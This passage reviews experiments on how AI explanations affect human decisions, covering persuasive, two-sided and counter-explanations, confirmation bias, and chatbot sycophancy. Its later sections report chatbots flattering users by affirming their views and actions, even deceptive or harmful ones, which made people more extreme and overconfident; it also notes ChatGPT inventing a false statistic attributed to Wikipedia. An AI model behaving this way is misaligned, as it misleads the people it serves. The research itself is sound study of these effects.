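Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. People followed the AI more often when they had an explanation, but only the neutral style produced a clear increase. The extremely persuasive explanations, some of which used exaggerated and manipulative language, seem to have put people off. This fits Koehler's finding, since a plain statement of reasons was enough to sway people and more forceful persuasion did not add to the effect.

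An increase in compliance should have raised accuracy a little, given how often GPT-4o was right. In a choice between two options, rejecting a wrong prediction means giving the right answer. The change in accuracy is therefore

p × R − (1 − p) × W

where p is the AI's accuracy, R is the rise in the share of right predictions that people accept, and W is the rise in the share of wrong ones. With p at 0.7, an increase of 10 percentage points in both gives 7 − 3, a gain of 4 points. The gain disappears if W is about 23 points when R is 10. When Marusich and colleagues looked at the two kinds of prediction separately, they found that acceptance of wrong predictions had risen as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some cases more. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling the two apart.

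That analysis was exploratory, meaning it was not planned in advance, and so was the count of people who were more accurate than the AI. About 30% were more accurate with the prediction alone and 31% with a neutral explanation, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive conditions. These differences were not statistically significant. The study is good evidence that explanations did not help much with these decisions, but weaker evidence that they did harm.

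Lukassen and colleagues asked whether explanations that score well for quality are also useful. They worked with a statistical model that predicts a French household's electricity use for the coming week. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned the statistical model's feature attributions into short narratives. In an earlier study, narratives of this kind had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The same two language models then acted as readers and carried out five tasks, with either a narrative or only the figures behind it.

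The narratives did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. In one task, readers estimating how far off a prediction was were right 45.0% of the time with the figures alone and 47.9% with the narrative as well, a difference well within chance. With a placebo narrative about a different week, the same two models were right 45.8% of the time. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.81 with the figures alone, 3.95 with the real narrative and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that an explanation raises confidence whatever it contains. The placebo's effect on confidence fell just short of significance, though, so this conclusion is plausible but not secure.

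The most worrying result came from a task in which the researchers tampered with the record of past electricity use. They made use look unusually low in cold weeks and unusually high in warm ones, so predictions based on the record were unreliable. The readers recognized 30% of these predictions as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one. The narratives described the false figures as if they made sense, which apparently reassured the readers. On genuine data, narratives slightly increased the share of predictions that readers correctly called reliable, from 95.0% to 98.3%. With equal numbers of genuine and tampered weeks, narratives would reduce overall accuracy from 62.5% to 56.7%.

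No people took part, so these results do not show how human readers would respond. Lukassen and colleagues think people may be even more susceptible to fluent text, but they did not test this. Both models are also well behind current ones, and a newer model might detect that a household's heating season had moved to July.

### Wrong reasons for right answers

Even when an answer is right, a persuasive explanation can mislead people about why, which harms them when they have to answer the next question alone. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested this with 160 people who learned to distinguish Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture. Participants classified six photographs of buildings unaided, then twelve with one of four kinds of help, then six more unaided.

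GPT-4o supplied the advice, and the researchers used only cases in which it named the right style. They also had it write incorrect explanations, which justified the right style with features of another style. For example, it might correctly label a building Art Nouveau but cite features of Art Deco. After the last photographs, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored their descriptions.

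| Help with the twelve photographs | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, unaided | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that incorrect explanations impair people's ability to do the task later, but their data support this only weakly. People who had read correct explanations later scored about nine points higher than people who had read incorrect ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and much of it existed before anyone saw an explanation. From the first unaided test to the last, the group with correct explanations improved by 13.7 points and the group with incorrect ones by 11.2, a difference of 2.5 points. People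 with incorrect explanations did about as well afterwards as people who had received advice alone.

There is better evidence that incorrect explanations harmed people's understanding. Participants who had read them described the styles significantly worse than participants who had seen only the advice (54.6% against 62.4%). They still picked the right style fairly often, perhaps because they had seen twelve correctly labelled buildings, but being less able to say what distinguished it could matter if they had to teach somebody else or classify an unusual building.

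The same experiment also found that people given incorrect explanations followed the advice about as often as people given none, and significantly less often than people given correct explanations. This counts against the simplest version of the persuasion view, that any explanation makes advice more convincing. The content of the explanations therefore made some difference, even to people who knew little about architecture.

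### How far the cost of checking explains these results

Researchers who think explanations can help reply that many of these experiments gave people no easy way to check the AI's answers. In the Stanford HAI article, Vasconcelos gives the example of a reading task in which studying the AI's summary and explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

The reply accounts well for the income and school profiles. No explanation can confirm that a stranger earns above a certain amount, and GPT-4o's narratives could do little more than interpret details participants could already see. The reply also accounts for the electricity predictions, where the narratives restated figures readers could see. The cost-benefit account would not predict better decisions in either case.

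However, the effort of checking can explain only why an explanation fails to help, not why people would accept more wrong answers with an explanation than without one. Evaluators in the innovation challenge had the same entries to read whether or not they saw a rationale, so checking was no harder for those who did. If they checked less, the rationale must have made checking seem less worthwhile. The cost-benefit account allows for this, because an explanation can raise people's estimate of the system's accuracy, which is also what the persuasion view claims.

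The reply also doesn't cover the architecture experiment. During the main task, participants could open a description of each style with one click and compare it with the explanation, so checking took fairly little effort. They had little reason to check, since the advice was right and they were earning a small bonus for each correct answer. A person who sensibly weighs effort against benefit may therefore still form a false idea of why an answer is right.

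The persuasion view does not easily explain the results on law-school admission questions, where ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people accept more right answers and also correct more wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the support they received. Trust averaged 4.45 out of 5 among those who read ChatGPT-5's explanations, compared with 3.80 among those who read explanations by human experts, taken from the 2021 experiment by Bansal's team. The difference in trust was not statistically significant, but the group that reported the most trust also corrected the most errors. People can trust a source and still read its argument critically, at least when they can see both the argument and the question.

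Given these failures, Afroogh and colleagues propose that developers stop trying to win users' trust with after-the-fact explanations of opaque models, and that qualified experts test and certify the systems' predictions instead. Certification would give people a sounder basis for trust than fluent explanations do, but users would still have to work out which of a certified system's answers are wrong.

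## The view that explanations help when they present the case against an answer

Nearly all the explanations in the experiments so far argued for the AI's answer. Some researchers think this is the main reason the explanations exposed so few mistakes. Someone who already leans towards an answer can usually think of reasons for it, and an explanation in its favour gives her one more. Confirmation bias makes her unlikely to look for reasons against it. A counter-explanation gives her reasons the answer might be wrong, so she doesn't have to look for them herself.

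A counter-explanation should also make checking more worthwhile. Suppose that, in the earlier example, it lowers the user's estimate of the system's accuracy from 80% to 70% and, by naming the most likely flaw, raises her chance of spotting an error from 50% to 90%. Checking is then worth 0.3 × 0.9 × $1, or 27 cents, up from 10 cents with no explanation.

### Considering the opposite

The idea is much older than chatbots. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued that several biases share a single source, people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, which Francis Bacon had noticed centuries before. They ran two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. They explicitly told some participants to consider the opposite, gave others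 materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice, and told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

In *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of methods for reducing bias, Axt and To (2024) describe the explicit instruction as telling people who read a scientific study to ask themselves whether they would think as well of it if it had reached the opposite conclusion. For example, a supporter of the death penalty reads a study finding that it deters murder and judges the methods sound. She then imagines the same methods showing that the death penalty does not deter murder. If she would now object that the researchers looked at too few states, that fault also applies to the study she read.

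Asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair did. A likely reason is that telling people to be fair gives them a goal but no method. People build one-sided cases unwittingly, as Nickerson stressed, so someone told to be fair may conclude that she already is. The comparison is also evidence against the common worry that participants simply do what the experimenter seems to want, because the instruction to be unbiased made the experimenters' wishes plainer but reduced bias less.

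Overconfidence may arise in a similar way. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggested that people judge how sure they are while trying to justify the answer they chose, and so disregard the evidence against it. Axt and To report that people became less overconfident about trivia questions after listing reasons why their answers might be wrong. When people estimated quantities such as the weight of a grand piano, averaging their guess with an imaginary person's guess also brought them closer to the right answer if that person disagreed with them than if that person agreed.

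Psychologists have several accounts of why this works, each with different implications for AI. In one account that Axt and To describe, people settle on a view between the possibilities. In another, they become less certain. Either would move everyone towards the middle, including people who were right. In a third, people judge each possibility by how easily they can imagine it. That could help them tell true beliefs from false ones, because it is often hard to invent a good story against something true. But if a chatbot writes the opposing story, the reader no longer notices how hard it was to invent.

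The method can also fail. Axt and To describe an experiment in which considering an alternative had no effect unless people found the alternative believable. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, a study of police investigations, 293 people rated the guilt of an innocent suspect. Prompting them to try to prove themselves wrong did not make their ratings more accurate, even when they were also prompted to focus on the evidence instead of the suspect. The researchers suspect that the prompts were too brief, and that demanding instructions may lead people to rely on intuition again.

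People who struggle to think of opposing reasons may do better if someone supplies them. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, showed people an invented study suggesting that firefighters who take risks are better at their jobs, then told them it was made up. Of 366 people, 251 still viewed risk-taking more favorably than they had at the start. This group's rating had risen from about 4.0 to about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means that risk-taking makes no difference. The rating then fell to 4.78 among those who wrote at least three arguments for the opposite view, and to 3.87, slightly below where they had begun, among those who read three ready-made arguments. It hardly changed in a control group.

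Ready-made arguments clearly changed opinions more, but they may not have improved anyone's reasoning. Three good arguments might have moved people just as far if the original study had been genuine.

### Ways for an AI system to give the other side

Suppose a gardener shows a chatbot a photo of a drooping tomato plant with yellow lower leaves, and the chatbot concludes that she has overwatered it. A one-sided explanation would point to the soggy soil. A counter-explanation would keep the conclusion but add that a nitrogen shortage also turns the lower leaves yellow first. A two-sided explanation would give the case for and against overwatering, and might leave the verdict to her.

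The chatbot could also ask her a question, such as whether the soil would be this wet if the plant were thirsty. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested this with 204 people who judged whether statements on divisive social topics were logically valid. People who got questions from the AI spotted more of the flawed statements than people who got ordinary explanations or no help. A question gives the reader no conclusion to adopt, so she has to work one out. But the AI in this experiment was always right, and a question based on a mistake could also mislead people.

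Another design starts from the mistake that the user is likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had a system predict what a person would probably choose and then explain how its own choice differed. Many gardeners assume that a drooping plant needs water, so the chatbot would explain that waterlogged roots cannot take up water properly, which also makes the leaves droop. In an experiment with 628 people, such explanations improved people's ability to decide without help more than ordinary explanations did, without making their decisions with the AI less accurate. But this design presents the case against the user's likely answer rather than the AI's. If the gardener is right and the chatbot is wrong, it may talk her out of a correct belief.

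In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes that people put forward their own hypotheses and the system give evidence for and against each, without recommending an answer. If the gardener suspects a fungus, the chatbot lists the signs for and against it, then does the same for any other cause she wants to consider. This keeps her from accepting a wrong recommendation, but she also loses the benefit of right ones, which can be large when the system knows more than she does. And if she only asks about fungi, she may repeat the error of Wason's participants, who tested only the rule they had in mind.

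### Counter-explanations at moments of high trust

Presenting the case against every AI answer will cast doubt on the right ones too. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore tried giving counter-explanations only when people trusted the AI most. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, gave a final answer, learned which answer was correct, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

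Graduates answered two-option school science questions, and doctors chose from four possible diagnoses. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time, but some of the graduates had a version that overstated its confidence and was right 64% of the time. The researchers looked only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

Before any explanations were added, doctors' reliance on the AI varied with their trust in it. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times.

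In the main experiments, when people rated their trust in the AI at 9 or 10, it added one or two reasons, written in advance by GPT-4o, why its next answer might be wrong. People who saw these reasons overrelied on the AI 10–23% less than equally trusting people who saw no explanation, depending on the task and the version of the AI, and their decisions were 8–20% more accurate. The sum of overreliance and underreliance fell by 19–36%. In at least one setting, this sum fell by more than overreliance did, so underreliance must also have fallen there, which means the reasons did more than make people suspicious of everything.

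Other participants got an explanation supporting the AI's answer whenever their trust was 4 or lower. This reduced underreliance at those moments by 13–31%. In a further experiment, participants got a supporting explanation when their trust was low and a counter-explanation when it was high. They made more accurate decisions overall than people who got only one type of explanation.

Showing a counter-explanation for every answer worked less well. With the overconfident AI, highly trusting people who saw counter-explanations every time did worse than those who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine counter-explanations less closely when every answer comes with one.

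It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the content of the counter-explanations. On the science questions, making highly trusting people wait ten seconds before their final answer also reduced inappropriate reliance and improved their decisions. Reading a counter-explanation also takes time, and some repeated the reasons for the AI's answer before raising a doubt.

In the last experiment, 60 people answered science questions with a real language model, Meta's small LLaMA-3.1-8B, instead of the simulation. When trust was high, overreliance was 42.4% with counter-explanations and 56.4% without them. When trust was low, underreliance was 44.4% with supporting explanations and 65.1% without them. Srinivasan and Thomason give no significance test for these figures.

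The way this system produced counter-explanations may have helped. The model attempted each question ten times and gave its most common answer. A counter-explanation was the reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer, and there was none if all ten attempts agreed. A model's answer is more likely to be wrong when its attempts differ, so the presence of a counter-explanation may have been a useful warning even to people who did not follow its argument.

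Ordinary chatbots do not ask for a trust rating after every answer, and trust is difficult to infer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating it from the record of a session, and none was good at identifying moments of very high or very low trust. Their participants also learned immediately whether each answer was right, but chatbot users often don't. High trust doesn't reliably show that a warning is needed, because it may be justified if the system is much more accurate than the user.

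### Both sides, or the sources themselves

A system can give two-sided explanations without knowing how much the user trusts it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested these explanations using ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Eighty people each judged 20 factual claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to try to fool readers.

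Each of the five groups had 16 people. The first saw only the claims, and the second also saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation. The third saw ChatGPT's best case that the claim was true beside its best case that it was false, with no verdict. The fourth read ten relevant passages from Wikipedia, and the fifth had both the passages and the second group's one-sided explanation. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time. The table separates the claims it got right from those it got wrong.

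| Shown with the claim | People correct where ChatGPT's verdict was right | People correct where ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Where ChatGPT was wrong, people with the two-sided explanation did much better than people with the one-sided one. Where it was right, they did worse, and both differences were statistically significant. Which format is better overall therefore depends on how often the system is right. If p is that share, the two formats give equal accuracy when

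0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.6. Below 60% the two-sided explanation is better, and above it the one-sided explanation is. If the same percentages applied to a system that was right 95% of the time, people would judge about 84% of claims correctly with one-sided explanations and 72% with two-sided ones. The average would then favour the one-sided format even though it leaves people nearly defenceless against the remaining errors.

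Some of the difference may arise because the two-sided explanation gave no verdict, so people had to reach their own instead of adopting ChatGPT's, as they could with the one-sided explanation. Si and colleagues did not test a two-sided explanation with a verdict, so their results do not separate the effect of adding the opposing case from that of removing the verdict.

The two-sided explanation was also no better than the Wikipedia passages. ChatGPT had written its explanations from those passages, so they could add little beyond a summary, and the summary sometimes introduced errors. The advantage of a one-sided explanation was speed, since people spent about one minute per claim with it and two and a half with the passages. People given both took 2.7 minutes and were not significantly more accurate than people given only the passages.

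### Convincing cases for false answers

The main objection to giving both sides is that a language model can argue well for the wrong one. The experiment included the false claim that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager, when he ranked fifth. ChatGPT gave the correct rank when it argued against the claim, but when it argued for the claim, it ranked him third and attributed this to Wikipedia. A reader who knows nothing about baseball would see two confident paragraphs with different ranks and might not know which to believe.

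The readers in this experiment mostly went by which side seemed stronger, which was the reason in 41.8% of the written comments that Si and colleagues analysed. In another 26.9%, the two sides had ended up agreeing, because ChatGPT could not make a case for the false one or undermined it while trying. Asked to argue against a true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, it objected that Neptune has 14. Such blunders helped readers, but a better model will probably make fewer of them, so the method could become less useful as models improve. (Si and colleagues compare two-sided explanations to a single round of debate, a format that raises further problems when the judges already have strong beliefs.)

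A convincing objection is informative only if right and wrong answers get convincing objections at different rates. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and can write a convincing objection to 60% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, a reader who changes her mind whenever an objection convinces her will abandon 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones.

Some evidence suggests that language models explain their right and wrong answers differently. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, had DeepSeek-R1 sort film reviews, news stories and encyclopedia entries into categories and explain each choice. The study then used simple statistical models to find the words in each text that counted most for and against a category. In the news stories, explanations of right answers mentioned 53% of the top supporting words and 15% of the top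 opposing ones. For wrong answers, the figures were 47% and 25%. The other two collections showed the same pattern.

Whether an attentive reader could use the "opposing" words in an explanation to catch a wrong answer depends on what those words oppose. Patil is inconsistent about this, describing them in some places as counting against DeepSeek-R1's answer and in others as counting against the category that the statistical model chose. For example, a review might praise "a brilliant cast" in an otherwise dull film. If DeepSeek-R1 wrongly calls the review positive and the statistical model correctly calls it negative, the word "brilliant" opposes the statistical model's choice but supports DeepSeek-R1's mistake, so an explanation that quotes it makes a plausible case for the wrong answer.

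One of Patil's checks fits this second reading better. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose to 87.7% when he deleted the opposing words from the news stories, compared with 85.4% when he deleted words at random, so the opposing words had probably been misleading the model. They could mislead a reader in the same way. But no people read the explanations in this study, and counting the words in an explanation does not measure how convincing it is.

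## Whether explanations weaken or strengthen what people already believe

Someone who reads an ordinary explanation, which only gives the reasons for an answer, often already has a view. For example, an estate agent who reads why an AI system values a flat at a certain price has her own ideas about what buyers pay for, and the explanation may agree or conflict with them. If confirmation bias affects her reading, she will learn more from an explanation that agrees with her.

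### Lending money and pricing flats

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, tested this with feature attributions in two experiments. In the first, 607 people recruited online played an investment game. Each started with 10 units of money and saw ten traits of a borrower, such as how patient, agreeable or competitive the borrower was. Investors who kept their money still had 10. Those who lent it ended up with 20 if the borrower repaid them and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had chosen whether to repay in an earlier study.

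Participants made ten lending decisions alone, then twenty with an AI system's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, then the original ten again without help. One group saw only the predictions. The other also saw coloured bars showing how much each trait had raised or lowered the predicted chance of repayment. Bauer and colleagues inferred participants' beliefs by estimating how strongly each trait affected their willingness to lend. For example, someone who lends to nine in ten patient borrowers but only four in ten impatient ones seems to think patience matters.

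Predictions alone had no lasting effect on these beliefs. Explanations did, but mainly where they agreed with what people already thought. From the start, people had treated competitiveness as a bad sign and patience as a good one, and the bars in the explanations supported both ideas. In the final ten decisions, people gave competitiveness 149% more weight and patience 59% more because they had seen the bars. They had relied most on agreeableness, which the AI almost ignored. They gave it 45% less weight while the bars were on the screen, then went back to relying on it as before.

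One of the strengthened beliefs, that the most competitive borrowers are more likely to default, was misleading. These borrowers repaid 77% of the time and the others 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people who saw only the prediction overruled it 21% of the time, compared with 47% for people who also saw the bars. A long bar for competitiveness could point towards default even when the other bars outweighed it, and people seem to have focused on the bar that matched their suspicion.

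Both groups began at about 60% accuracy. With the AI's help, people who saw the bars fell to 57.5%, while those who saw only predictions rose to 63.1%. The gap remained after the help ended, when the groups scored 56.5% and 62.7%, respectively. The AI was right 69% of the time. Explanations made people follow an AI more in several of the experiments described earlier, but here they had the opposite effect because they gave people a reason to prefer their own suspicion to the overall prediction.

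The second experiment measured beliefs directly. In it, 153 property professionals, with an average of almost 14 years in the industry, priced flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. They used sliders to show how many euros per square metre they thought the city, a balcony and the local share of Green voters each added or subtracted. They then priced eight more flats with no help, with an AI's predictions, or with both the predictions and the AI's figure for each feature. Finally, they set the sliders again.

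Bauer and colleagues described the change in belief as a weighted average:

belief after = a × belief before + (1 − a) × explanation

If a is 1, the person ignores the explanation, and if a is 0, she adopts it completely. For example, an agent who thinks a balcony adds 200 euros, reads that it adds 600 and settles on 300 has an a of 0.75.

The beliefs of experts who saw explanations moved by an average of 299 euros, compared with 165 for those who saw only predictions and 166 for those who had no help. People rarely set a slider to exactly the same place twice, so only the extra 130 euros or so is the effect of the explanations.

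The researchers counted an explanation as confirming if it agreed with the expert about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. They then estimated how far the final belief moved for each euro in the explanation. (They estimated this separately from the weight on the earlier belief, so the two need not add up to 1.)

| Experts' beliefs | Pull of a conflicting explanation | Pull of a confirming explanation |
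|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Held with low confidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Held with high confidence | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Conflicting explanations weakened beliefs, but by less than confirming ones strengthened them. Confirming explanations had almost the same effect however confident people were, while conflicting ones had less than half as much effect on beliefs held with high confidence as on those held with low confidence. For low-confidence beliefs, the difference between the two kinds of explanation was not statistically significant. An ordinary explanation can therefore correct a tentative mistake fairly well, but has much less effect on a confident one.

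The experts also applied their new beliefs in a city where those beliefs may not have held. At the end, each expert priced one flat without help in Chemnitz, a medium-sized eastern German city whose housing market works very differently.

| Help the experts had received earlier | Average estimate, few Green voters | Average estimate, many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| None | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Predictions | €5,141 | €4,600 |
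| Predictions and explanations | €3,140 | €6,092 |

In the explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne, the price difference between districts with many and few Green voters was about 1,265 euros per square metre. Experts who had seen those explanations applied a difference of nearly 3,000 euros in Chemnitz. The effect came mostly from those who had changed their minds most about Green voters. Their estimates did not become significantly less accurate, and the groups were small, but the effect shows that an explanation can alter decisions well beyond the one it explains.

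### Whether trusting advice that agrees is a bias

Bauer and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to confirmation bias. They argue that a rational person would give an explanation the same weight whether or not she agreed with it. That is true if she already knows how reliable the AI is, but otherwise its agreement with her is evidence about its reliability.

Suppose a psychologist chooses between two diagnoses and is right 80% of the time. She thinks a new AI system is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). A good system would agree with her in 74% of cases, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a useless one in 50%. When the system agrees with her, the probability that it is good rises from 50% to about 60%. When it disagrees, the probability falls to 34%. If she is right 95% of the time, disagreement lowers it to 22%, so the more accurate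 she is, the more sceptical she should be of a system that disagrees with her. If she is right only half the time, agreement is no evidence that the system is good.

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental-health professionals and psychology students patient descriptions and assessments from a mock AI system. Participants trusted the AI's recommendations more, and were more willing to accept them, when the recommendations matched their own first diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were more sceptical when the AI disagreed with them.

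Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias, though it also protects people from faulty advice. Whether it was a mistake depends on how accurate the participants were. Claimed expertise is a poor guide to accuracy, and a psychologist who overrates her own judgement will dismiss good advice and think she has good reason to.

The experts in these studies resisted advice that contradicted them, but people without training may accept it easily. In *What's the Difference?* by Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), 81 people, most of them under 35, read eight descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses for each. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7, then heard a recommendation, presented as coming from an AI, with two or three sentences of reasons. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance so that half would agree with each person's choices and half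 would contradict them.

People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases after a contradiction and in 1.2% after agreement. Agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 points, but contradiction lowered it by only 0.09. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret this difference in confidence as confirmation bias, because someone equally open to both kinds of evidence should lose about as much confidence from contradiction as they gain from agreement.

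This does not follow when there are three options. Suppose someone gives her own diagnosis a 60% chance and the other two 20% each. The AI is right 70% of the time, and its errors are split evenly between the wrong options. If the AI agrees with her, her confidence should rise to about 88%. If it recommends one of the other diagnoses, she should switch to that one with 54% confidence. Her confidence has hardly changed, but only because it now refers to a different diagnosis. In the experiment, people who switched were slightly more confident in their new choice than they had been in their old one.

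People who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted them provide a better test. Their confidence fell by 0.36 points, much less than it usually rose when the AI agreed. This fits confirmation bias, but these were also the people the AI's reasons had failed to convince. The researchers didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment cannot show whether listening to the AI improved or worsened people's judgements.

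Half of the recommendations came in a human-like voice, with breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat, machine-like one. People found the human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy, but it didn't significantly change their choices or their confidence. Those depended on whether the recommendation agreed with them.

However, giving people information beforehand reduced this bias in Ha and Kim's *Improving Trust in AI with Mitigating Confirmation Bias*, which combined four debiasing conditions with three types of explanation. This may be because information that comes first can affect how people read an explanation, whereas information that comes later has to change a conclusion they have already drawn. Written explanations also won more trust than visual ones. Neither result shows that people made more accurate decisions, because reducing bias towards one's own view helps only if that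 view is wrong or held too confidently.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

The AI systems in these experiments gave the same explanation whatever the user thought. A chatbot can instead fit its explanation to the user's opinion, even if she never states it outright. In research described by Penn State, language models mirrored a user's political views more when they could infer those views accurately from the conversation.

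Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested the effects of chatbots agreeing with people in three experiments with 3,285 participants. The journalist Vladimir Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm the person's view, told it to question that view, or gave it no instructions. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. Participants rated their attitude to gun control and their certainty about it before and after the conversation. The later experiments added newer models and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

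Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People still preferred the sycophantic chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

Sycophancy has similar effects in personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Science*) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when the actions involved deception or other harms. The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, described in the paper's 2025 version, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility.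 According to Stanford University (2026), where the researchers work, it also made them more certain they were right and less empathetic, but they still preferred it.

These results show that an agreeable chatbot has different effects from a more critical one, but not that talking to an ordinary chatbot entrenches people in their views more than talking to none. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that Cheng's team compared two kinds of AI with each other, and that the standard chatbots in the experiments by Rathje's team had no effect on political attitudes.

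Conlon and Schwardmann therefore included a group with no chatbot. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each, from a set of 30 that included forecasting share prices, estimating a tax bill and dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned, for example towards giving the stranger a lot or a little. They then decided without help, after chatting for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

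The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet chatting with it narrowed the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions by roughly a fifth, from about 1.03 standard deviations without a chat to about 0.81 with one. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations favoured the user, and the gap was about the same as with no chat. Greater sycophancy therefore had an effect in the same direction as in the political experiments, but it only cancelled the conversation's benefit.

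The ordinary chats also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, and made people more confident in their decisions. Higher confidence after talking to a chatbot therefore doesn't always mean that it has flattered someone into a mistake. But few people have strong feelings about a tax calculation, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on questions tied to people's identity.

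### How the chatbot chose its reasons

A chatbot can strengthen a false belief without giving any false information. Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* with a version of Wason's number task. They told 557 people that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, people guessed the rule, said how likely their guess was to be right, and received another sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. The conditions below differ in how the chatbot chose its sequences.

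| How the chatbot chose its sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To break the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A chatbot given no instructions on how to choose sequences had much the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. People became surer of their guesses, though hardly any found the rule. Random sequences worked best, although more people in that group dropped out before giving a final rating.

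An explanation can weaken a false belief without leading people to a true one. Sequences that contradicted a person's guess greatly lowered confidence, but they did not lead significantly more people to the rule than sequences that fitted the guess. Someone whose guess is contradicted may adopt another that is just as narrow. For example, 2-8-14 shows that the numbers need not rise by two, but someone could then conclude that they must rise in equal steps.

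Batista and Griffiths also prove that this can happen to a perfectly rational person who has no confirmation bias. Suppose she is considering two rules for sequences of even numbers from 2 to 20: "each number is two more than the last", which 8 sequences fit, and "any three even numbers", which 1,000 fit. If the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 would be 125 times as likely to appear under the narrow rule (1 in 8) as under the broad one (1 in 1,000), which would be strong evidence for the narrow rule.

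But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it fitted her guess, she would have seen a sequence like it under either rule. The likelihood ratio is 1, so she has learned nothing. Her only mistake is misjudging how the chatbot chose its example. Batista and Griffiths show that many such users each become surer of their own guess, while their average beliefs move no closer to the truth.

If a chatbot would have given the same reasons whether the user was right or wrong, those reasons are no evidence for her view, even if they are all true. An explanation can weaken a mistaken belief only if it includes something that would be unlikely to appear if the belief were correct. The number sequences that fitted people's guesses never did this, but the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment often did, because 38% of the considerations it raised went against the user.

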